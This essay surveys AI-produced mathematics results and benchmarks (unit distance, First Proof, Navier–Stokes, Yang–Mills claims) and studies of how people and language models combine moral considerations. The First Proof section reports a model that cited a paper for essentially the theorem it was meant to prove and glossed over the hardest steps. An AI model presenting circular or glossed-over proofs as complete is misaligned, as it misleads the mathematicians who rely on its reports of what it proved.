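If you mark $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points at unit intervals gives $n-1$ pairs, but a square grid does better at the right scale. For example, 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. If you shrink the grid until that distance is 1, nearly every point has 16 partners. Larger grids can give each point more partners, but the number grows very slowly. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs in a large enough set is less than $n$ raised to that exponent.

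In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The grid's points correspond to numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2=-1$. These belong to a number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. This field has degree 2, which means that it takes two fractions to specify each of its numbers. The counterexample uses fields whose degree, $2f$, grows without limit:

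1. Each field supplies a regular grid in a space with $f$ coordinates, where each coordinate is itself a point in a plane.
2. For suitable fields, at least $u^f$ different moves along the grid shift every coordinate by exactly one unit.
3. Keep the $n$ grid points inside a large box and look only at their first coordinates, which are $n$ points in the plane. Two points that differ by one of these moves are now exactly one unit apart.
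4. A move can take a point near the edge out of the box. Suppose that at least one point in $c^f$ is far enough from the edge, and that the box contains at most $C^f$ points. Then the number of pairs is at least

$$\tfrac12\,n\left(\frac{u}{c}\right)^f \ge \tfrac12\,n^{1+\delta}, \qquad \delta=\frac{\log(u/c)}{\log C}.$$

If $u$ is greater than $c$, and none of the three constants changes as $f$ grows, then $\delta$ is a fixed positive number and the conjecture is false. In Alon and colleagues' explicit example, $\delta$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$.

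Much of this was already known. Number theorists could build fields of growing degree while keeping the constants under control, and had used them for codes and sphere packing, where a high-dimensional grid is natural to try. They had also used an argument much like the one that counts the moves in step 2. According to Alon and colleagues, one new ingredient was letting the degree grow. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so few had a reason to look for a counterexample.

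The proof is only a few pages long, though it relies on established theorems, so its length doesn't explain why nobody had found it in 80 years. Once people had seen the idea, they could use it quickly. Will Sawin simplified the choice of prime numbers in the argument, and *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) used the same basic strategy to get a definite exponent, which OpenAI's proof had not given. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

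*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. This is easy to believe in hindsight but hard to test. Even if it is true, the difficulty lay in deciding to look for a counterexample using algebraic number theory, and counting the steps in the proof would not reveal that difficulty.

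### Leaving the usual framing

Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Examples include the primes and the set {6, 10, 15}. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a proof less than a page long.

*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that specialists began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability theory, whereas the model kept to the original terms. *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (Physics World, 2026) attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős himself. According to both articles, the model succeeded by not using that framing. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the proof to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human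 aesthetics and convention".

This is a clear case of representation choice in which expertise may have been a handicap. Solvers of the mutilated chessboard problem have to add colours to it, whereas specialists here needed to remove something they had added. There is little doubt that the proof is correct, because Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto had it translated into Lean and checked automatically. Its importance is more a matter of opinion, though Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said he found the result "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

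### Gowers's trials

Timothy Gowers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson about the possible sizes of sets of sums. For example, adding pairs of numbers from {1, 2, 3}, with repeats allowed, gives five different totals, while {1, 2, 4} gives six. Nathanson wanted to know how efficiently one can construct sets with a prescribed property, and had proved an exponential bound.

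The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* reports that the model took 17 minutes to produce a construction with a quadratic bound, which is the best possible. The improvement is like going from $2^{20}$, which is over a million, to $20^2$, which is 400. The model replaced one component of Nathanson's proof with a more efficient one that was well known in combinatorics, though its use here wasn't obvious. Gowers checked the argument.

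Gowers then tried a more general version of the problem, for which Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already proved an exponential bound. Rajagopal considered the model's first improvement a routine modification of his own work. Gowers asked for a further improvement, and within about an hour the model had reduced the bound to a polynomial by compressing certain algebraic structures into a much smaller range of numbers while keeping the properties the proof needed. Rajagopal considered the result almost certainly correct. He said that the idea was, as far as he could tell, "completely original", and that he would have been proud to think of it after a week or two.

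Rajagopal knew the earlier proof better than anyone, so he was well placed to notice a borrowed idea. But he was not an independent referee, and nobody can remember all of mathematics. He pointed out that the model's methods were similar to his own. Gowers thought the work built heavily on Rajagopal's ideas and would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics.

### Recombination and new ideas

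*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* divides AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The essay's best example of a counterexample is the one to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. This counterexample was easy to check but hard to find among the many possibilities. The essay's example of a new application is the unit distance proof. It argues that none of the results required developing an extensive new theory.

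On this reading, the models' advantage is breadth. If there are 2,000 techniques and 2,000 open problems, there are four million ways to pair a technique with a problem, but a specialist who knows 50 of each can consider only 2,500. A model could try many more pairs, and one of them might be a connection that a specialist would need rare insight to see. This reading fits Nathanson's problem well, since both the technique and the proof it improved had already been published.

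But recombination and originality aren't clearly separate. Poincaré's idea on the omnibus also connected two existing subjects, and Litt says in Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." Arul Shankar, a number theorist who helped write up the unit distance proof, thinks models can have original and ingenious ideas and carry them out, although his remark appears in OpenAI's own announcement.

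In May 2026 Litt also raised a puzzle for anyone who thinks breadth is enough. He wondered why models were not already making big discoveries, when they had more mathematical knowledge than any person, reasoned well and never got tired. They may have lacked ideas of some other kind. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics, told Physics World that month that building theories was "completely out of reach". Or they may not yet have been able to write long proofs; Castelvecchi reported that their limit was then three or four pages.

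### First Proof

To separate these explanations, we would need to know how much of a problem's difficulty lies in finding the idea and how much in the work that follows. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, rates each problem on background, creativity and execution. The background rating runs from school mathematics to research level. The creativity rating estimates how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the execution rating estimates how many more hours it would take to reach the answer. The execution rating should predict failure best if long chains of steps are the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is finding ideas, the creativity rating should be the best predictor, and the background rating should matter little for models with very wide knowledge.

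First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, is a rougher version of this test. Its problems arose in the contributors' own work, and the contributors have solved them but not published the solutions. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the problems test only the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework for answering it are already in place.

The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers' own tests produced correct proofs for only two of the ten problems, and one of those nearly matched an existing proof. OpenAI claimed that six of its ten solutions were probably right, but human experts had given its models feedback, and other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* credits the entrants together with solving over half the problems, "with varying levels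 of autonomy".

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test than that of the first batch, using ten problems. The researchers ran four AI systems themselves, gave them no human help, and had at least two expert referees assess each proof. Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly by a team in Zurich, produced passing proofs for six problems and probably missed a seventh because of a technical fault. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each produced five, and a harness from Princeton produced one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

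Before the tests, the contributors described how hard their problems had been. Six gave figures for their own work:

| Field | Time the contributors spent | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
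| Lattice theory | four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| Discrete geometry | about four years, on the original version | 3 of 4 |

Six problems are too few to measure a trend, but the time people needed was clearly a poor guide to whether the systems would succeed. The discrete geometry problem shows why. It is a variant of a question about how short a strip of paper can be and still twist into a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz worked on the original question on and off for about four years and published a proof. All three systems that passed adapted his proof. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew it could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

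All ten problems had solutions of at most eight pages, so the failures weren't caused by very long proofs. They also don't fit the $p^n$ model, in which every step has the same small chance of going wrong. Under that model, most mistakes would occur in the routine steps, because there are more of them. But Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, then deduced the answer from that theorem.

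Other proofs contained real ideas. For the problem on stochastic equations, which describe systems subject to random noise, ProofCouncil took a different approach from the contributors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. In a probability problem, the contributors thought the most important step was noticing a link to a conjecture about sums of numbers. None of the systems noticed the link, but ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer that included a new family of cases.

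First Proof (2026) published a third batch of problems on 14 October, with solutions of up to twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, none. Every problem had at least one correct solution. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from June, because both the problems and the marking had changed. ProofCouncil used Astra as one of its models, so more attempts and more checking solved some problems that a single attempt had not. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra.

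### Navier–Stokes and very long proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down by developing a singularity, and OpenAI concluded that they can. The company released a paper and a Lean proof.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. So the answer is probably right, but the paper doesn't reliably explain why.

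*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use. People had digested the proof for the unit distance problem and could point to the new ingredient. Without an intelligible proof, mathematicians can't tell what made the problem hard, or whether the decisive step was a new idea, an old one from another field or thousands of careful estimates. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) finds that AI solutions are often messy and poorly motivated, unlike the proofs Gowers hopes to generate, but allows that they may contain important new ideas.

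OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Their status in mid-November was as follows:

- The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs if it is to point in every direction. Mathematicians had established it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number. It has released the proof for experts to study.
- The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that every algorithm for a basic form of the SAT problem needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI claims to have disproved it, and has released this argument too. Even if the disproof is right, it need not make such problems quick to solve, since a time of $2^{\sqrt n}$ would refute the hypothesis and still grow faster than any polynomial.
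- Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claims to have proved that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, which is the first half of another Millennium problem.

The Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not released it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists on a committee that OpenAI convened declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code address the right problem, but they don't claim to understand the written proof fully. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI has proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem excludes. If so, the result could be correct but leave half of the prize problem unsolved.

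Of all these results, this one gives the most support to step-chaining. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thought Balaban's approach was very complex but had no fundamental obstacle, and he believes that "ten Balabans" would have completed it by the 1990s. A system that can work reliably for a thousand pages could do the work of the additional mathematicians Witten imagined. But Witten thinks the second half of the problem, proving that the theory has no massless particles, is still far from solved because there is no comparable work to build on.

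Length had been a barrier only months earlier, and a proof this long almost certainly depends on checking and repair. According to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the company had a written proof on 9 September but didn't finish the Lean version until 16 October.

### Failures nobody announces

A company that announces a solved problem needn't say how many others it tried. Alon and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced the unit distance argument in one shot, but we can't infer from this how often the model failed on other problems. If a lab tries 1,000 problems and has a 1% chance of solving each, it can expect about ten successes, and each will look impressive by itself. Terence Tao described the situation in early 2026 as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

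Computing costs are also mostly hidden. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Millennium problems. With that budget, a system can try an enormous number of approaches, and as with random points in olympiad geometry, the finished proof doesn't include the failed ones. An academic has also suggested that the Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

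Systematic tests give a better idea of the success rate. When researchers ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia on 700 open problems, only 6.5% of its answers were usable. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown et al., 2026) later tested models on a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all of them, a stronger version of that model tried the ones left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and each attempt typically cost between 40 cents and two dollars.

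These numbers probably overstate what the model achieved. Another run of the same model judged 84% of the proposed solutions correct, but no experts checked them. Some counterexamples relied on careless wording in the conjecture. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. Many conjectures in recent papers may never have been seriously attempted by anyone except the people who posed them.

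Among the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check, the reviewing models classed about 60% as ones a specialist would try immediately, and the rest as standard variations on these. Most counterexamples needed a less obvious choice only in the third round, where the conjectures had already survived two attempts. Jenne and colleagues also counted what the responses contained, and found that the models stated and proved many lemmas but introduced very few definitions of their own. Most of these conjectures may not have needed new definitions, but definitions were crucial to Boolos's proof and to Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

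## How people and language models combine moral considerations

Philosophers disagree about whether moral reasons combine by addition, but researchers can measure how people combine them when making judgments. This requires many cases that combine the same few features in different ways. If a sum of the features' separate effects predicts people's verdicts about as well as a formula that allows every interaction between features, those judgments are mostly additive.

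### Choosing whom a car should kill

The Moral Machine is an online experiment about self-driving cars that has collected about forty million decisions from people in over 200 countries. Each dilemma shows two groups, and the participant decides which one the car should kill. In one dilemma, the car will kill a girl, an old woman and a dog if it stays in its lane, and a baby, a woman and a dog if it swerves. The first group is crossing illegally and the second legally. The experiment's twenty types of character make millions of dilemmas possible.

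Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted models to about 15 million of these decisions, all between two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gives each group a value:

$$V = \sum_i u_i n_i + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ in the group, and $u_i$ is how much each of them counts. The other two terms are penalties. One applies if the car has to swerve to save the group, and the other if the group is crossing illegally. The model then turns the two values into a probability:

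$$P(\text{save group 1}) = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}.$$

If one group's value is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts that about 73% of people will save it, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. In the example, the dogs add the same amount to both groups' values, so they should make no difference.

For comparison, the team trained a neural network that received the same facts about each dilemma and could combine them in any way.

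| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and penalties | 75.6% |
| Also six contrasts between the groups, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Also further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Also combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
| Also combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people answered the same dilemma | 80.4% |

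Guessing would be right half the time, so the plain sum covers 25.6 of the 30.4 percentage points between guessing and looking up the answer. The added terms together gain only another 1.2 points. (The last row slightly overstates the limit, because its lookup table includes the decisions it has to predict.) The neural network could have used much more complicated interactions, but it did no better than the best formula. These results favour a mostly additive account with a few interactions. The sum is also easier to learn, since it predicted better than the neural network until the network had many decisions to train on.

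### What the sum misses

The sum can be very wrong about particular kinds of case, despite its overall accuracy. Suppose the car will kill a person who is crossing illegally unless it swerves and kills an animal that is crossing legally. The sum includes a penalty for crossing illegally and another for swerving, and together they can outweigh the difference between a person and an animal. In one dilemma of this kind, the model predicted that about 70% of participants would let the car kill the person, but only 30% did. Participants seem to put humans before animals whatever the traffic signal shows, so crossing illegally counts for less when the alternative is an animal.

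Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a term for humans versus animals. The term depends on every character in both groups, and the researchers describe such contrasts as at least as complex as twenty-way interactions. But the rule "save humans before animals" is very simple, even though it involves many features.

Some apparent exceptions are probably noise. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. An error in the data seems a more likely explanation than some subtle feature of the dilemma, though a particularist could look for one.

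The team also ran new experiments to confirm some of the interactions. In one, participants chose between a child and an old person. In another version, each side also had an adult. According to the sum, the adults should cancel out:

$$(u_{\text{child}}+u_{\text{adult}})-(u_{\text{old}}+u_{\text{adult}})=u_{\text{child}}-u_{\text{old}}.$$

They mostly did when the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. When that side was crossing illegally, participants were less willing to save the child if an adult was there too. This is likely because people excuse a child for crossing illegally but not an adult. The team found a difference in three of the four comparisons where it had predicted one, and no difference in seven of the eight where it had predicted none.

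A second experiment is weaker evidence of interaction. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. This would also happen if people added considerations together and gave criminals less weight. The evidence for an interaction is that the fitted model worked better when the priority of humans over animals didn't extend to criminals.

The Moral Machine's dilemmas focus on six contrasts, including young and old, fit and fat, and high and low status, and these were also the first six terms that Agrawal and colleagues added. None of the dilemmas involves a promise, a debt or a friendship, so the data can't show how people combine those with other considerations. A formula that predicts people's choices may also predict their prejudices. For example, participants tended to save athletes before large people, but that is no reason to think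 that large people's lives matter less.

### Civilians and soldiers

In the Moral Machine, participants must choose one group or the other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let people compromise when judging a hypothetical war that country A is certain to win. If A doesn't bomb the other side's civilians, six million soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The researchers asked what A should do.

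Each of the 1,745 participants answered 21 versions of a story with different numbers, then answered all 21 again after a change in who was taking part willingly. In the basic story, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other two, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers.

Guzmán and colleagues checked whether participants contradicted themselves. For example, someone might choose sparing two million civilians and three million soldiers over another outcome in one version, then choose the other outcome in a version that offered both. Across the 21 versions, a participant could contradict themselves up to 152 times. Simulated participants who answered at random typically did so 61 times, but between 71% and 78% of real participants never did, depending on the story. Consistency is easy for someone who always spares every civilian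 or always saves every soldier. Even among people who chose compromises, about 60% never contradicted themselves.

People's judgments in this dilemma are therefore far from irregular. Consistency doesn't show that they are additive, however, because many rules with interactions are consistent too. The better evidence is the formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers. If we round one of its parameters to 2, the rightness of sparing $c$ million civilians and saving $s$ million soldiers is

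$$V=\sqrt{\alpha c}+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. Each group contributes a separate term, and the square roots mean that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. The table gives the fitted weights and the outcome that maximises $V$ in the example above.

| Who takes part willingly | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
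|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Neither group | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

Willingness changes how much each life counts, so it interacts with the number of lives. In Dancy's terms, it is an intensifier or an attenuator, meaning that it makes another reason stronger or weaker. Someone who applied the weights from one story to another would therefore choose the wrong compromise, even if they were right about which option each reason favors.

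The psychologist Joshua Greene instead proposes that an emotional alarm against harming people competes with slower reasoning about consequences. Guzmán and colleagues argue that an alarm that can't be weighed against other considerations would rule out compromises. Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), the team answers that he still hasn't explained why people's compromises are so consistent.

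### A grammar of moral judgment

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, thinks people judge an act by applying rules to its structure, much as they judge a sentence by rules of grammar they may be unable to state. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he argues that the mind first works out what an act causes, what the agent aims at, and which effects are means to that aim and which are side effects. It then applies rules such as a ban on battery and the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it.

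Mikhail's analysis would explain a well-known puzzle about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think you may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but may not push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Each act kills one person and saves five, so counting deaths can't explain the difference. On his analysis, the death on the side track is a side effect, whereas pushing the man is a battery and a means of stopping the trolley.

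If Mikhail is right, moral judgment is compositional without being additive. The same death can count differently depending on its place in the structure of the act, as a number can in an arithmetic expression. A learner who knew the rules could apply them to new cases of any length.

The most serious objection is that people may need to evaluate an act morally before they can work out its structure. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories, so the badness of the effect seems to influence whether people call it intentional. If moral judgement also influences how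 people separate means from side effects, then they don't identify the parts of an act before applying moral rules to them. Mikhail's defenders could reply that how people use the word "intentionally" is a poor guide to the unconscious analysis he describes.

In the war dilemma, 71% of Guzmán and colleagues' participants chose a compromise at least once, which a strict ban on killing civilians as a means would rule out. People may both follow moral rules and weigh considerations against each other.

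### Adding context to a simple act

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed collecting many people's moral judgments and looking for principles that explain them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents the language model Delphi as a way to do this on a much larger scale than earlier laboratory studies. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly by educated white Americans. On situations it hadn't seen, it agreed with people's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no examples to follow. Part of Delphi's lead may come from learning how these particular people used the labels.

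The team wanted to know whether Delphi could handle an act whose context changes its moral status. Their earlier paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), includes a series about skipping work:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Skipping work | wrong |
| Skipping work when you are sick | okay |
| Skipping work when you pretend to be sick | bad |
| Skipping work to visit the hospital | okay |
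| Skipping work to visit a museum | irresponsible |
| Skipping work because you feel lazy | wrong |
| Skipping optional work because you feel lazy | okay |

Delphi also labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations that add context to simple acts in this way. The earlier paper reports that Delphi labeled 88.7% of them correctly, 16.1 percentage points more than GPT-3. Delphi did only slightly worse on these than on ordinary unseen examples.

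These examples show that Delphi doesn't judge by the main act alone, but they don't show that it has learned any interactions. Suppose killing a bear counts for −5, saving a child for +6 and pleasing a child for +1. Killing a bear then totals −5, killing it to save a child +1, and killing it to please a child −4, which matches all three verdicts. To detect an interaction between two factors, researchers need at least four cases: the act with neither factor, with each factor alone, and with both. In the boxing example, where consent makes the force of a punch irrelevant, the four cases would be a light and a hard punch, each with and without consent.

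Delphi's training provides better evidence about learning from easy cases. Jiang and colleagues trained one version only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that also included longer descriptions, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The first version reached 87.1% accuracy and the second 89.7%, despite having only a seventh as many examples. As with chained mathematics problems, practising combinations was more useful than practising parts. But the version trained on simple acts was less than three points behind, so it could still make mostly accurate moral judgments without practice on combinations.

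That small difference may have another cause. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of its examples, or about 1,400. The model it was built on had probably already learned a lot from text about everyday life, including how acts and contexts go together. Training on simple examples may have taught Delphi to express this knowledge rather than to combine moral considerations. The team also measured complexity by grammar, and a long description might contain just one morally important fact.

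### Changing a few words

A small change in wording can leave the moral facts of a case unchanged or alter them completely. A model that combines considerations properly should keep its verdict when the facts stay the same and reconsider it when they change. Earlier models made both kinds of mistake.

Imbue's *The state of LLM ethical decision-making* summarises 2022 research that tested GPT-3 on everyday cases from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. With good prompts, GPT-3 gave the expected answers more often than human labellers did on average. But the researchers could easily reverse its answers with rewordings that barely changed the meaning. In many cases larger models did worse, giving the wrong answer with more confidence. Many of the labellers' mistakes came from misreading the case or clicking the wrong button.

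*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports the opposite failure. Four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, gave ratings close to people's on 30 moral scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words to alter the meaning of the scenarios. People changed their ratings accordingly, but the models' ratings hardly moved. For example, the models rated setting traps for both cats and rats as unethical, while people distinguished between the two.

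GPT-3's reversals look irregular, because its verdict changed when no moral consideration had. The later models were too rigid, since their verdicts stayed the same when an important consideration changed. Both failures could come from matching a case to familiar text, much as models matched fragments of multiplication problems. However, these models are old, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model can do well on the original wording of a case and still fail when the wording changes.

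### Similar cases and intermediate steps

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that training on moral examples mainly helps with situations that resemble those examples. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as fairness and respect for authority. Very different situations can involve the same type. In their data, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke cannabis both count as subverting authority.

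Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to identify moral categories. It learned its training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 brought no improvement on one collection of moral situations and little on another. Accuracy kept rising with more data on a comparison task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. Liu and colleagues conclude that moral categories depend on what a situation means in context, which a model can't easily learn from the words. Another possibility is that people disagree about the categories, in which case no amount of data would produce perfect scores.

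They then trained two larger models to give moral verdicts. In at least 97% of test cases, the models favoured the verdicts of training situations they represented as more similar to the test case. This fits the claim that the models rely on similarity, but a good moral reasoner would show the same pattern, because similar situations often deserve the same verdict. All the situations involved a single type of concern, so the study doesn't test how models combine several.

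The study suggests that an intermediate step can help. When Mistral-7B, one of the larger models, learned to name the type of concern before giving a verdict, the overlap between its wording and the expected verdict rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on one collection and from 0.07 to 0.31 on the other. Stating a general rule first, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs", helped just as much on the first collection but not on the second.

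More steps don't always improve moral judgments. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared ways of prompting Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model on the ETHICS benchmark. The model was right 91.4% of the time when it answered directly and 88.5% when it first made a plan. When it reviewed and corrected its own answer, accuracy fell to 82.0%, although it used about 25 times as much text. The extra steps should have helped if moral verdicts came from long chains of easy steps. But most ETHICS cases are deliberately uncontroversial, so the model may not need a chain of steps to get them right, and revising an answer that is already right can only introduce errors.

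### Marking moral reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, so it marks how a model reasons about them, using 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and gave each one a weight from −3 to +3. A response scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight.

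In one dilemma, a friend has cooked you an unappealing meal to show they care, and you must decide whether to force yourself to eat it. Suppose responses were scored on only three criteria: considering the friend's feelings (+3), suggesting a kind but honest reply (+2), and mocking the friend's cooking (−1). A response that considered the friend's feelings and didn't mock the cooking, but suggested no reply, would earn four of the six units of weight and score 67.

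This method is additive by design. The experts had to write criteria that each cover one aspect and don't overlap, and the score is a weighted sum. If two considerations matter only together, the score can't reflect this unless an expert has written a criterion for the combination. So a high score doesn't show that moral reasoning divides into separate parts. The method also can't show which verdict is right. When two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, their average scores were almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

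About a quarter of the criteria concern combination, since a response meets them by explaining how different considerations interact. The 14 models tested in 2025 satisfied 47.9% of these on average, compared with 52.7% of the criteria about identifying the relevant considerations. (The paper's text gives lower averages than its table of results, but the order is the same.) Every model did worse at explaining interactions than at identifying considerations. This is some evidence that models find combining considerations harder than identifying them, although the difference is small and the criteria about interactions may have been more demanding in other ways.

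*MOREBENCH* also compares these results with scores on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and two general benchmarks. The correlations range from −0.245 to 0.216, so the mathematics and programming scores barely help predict which of these models will do well.

The result is weaker than it looks, however, because the study covered only 14 models. A correlation below about 0.53 would not have stood out clearly from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers also scored the models' chains of thought instead of their final answers, so a model that weighed the considerations well without writing them down would have scored badly. For some companies' models, they had only summaries of the chains of thought. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their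 reasoning and so met more criteria.
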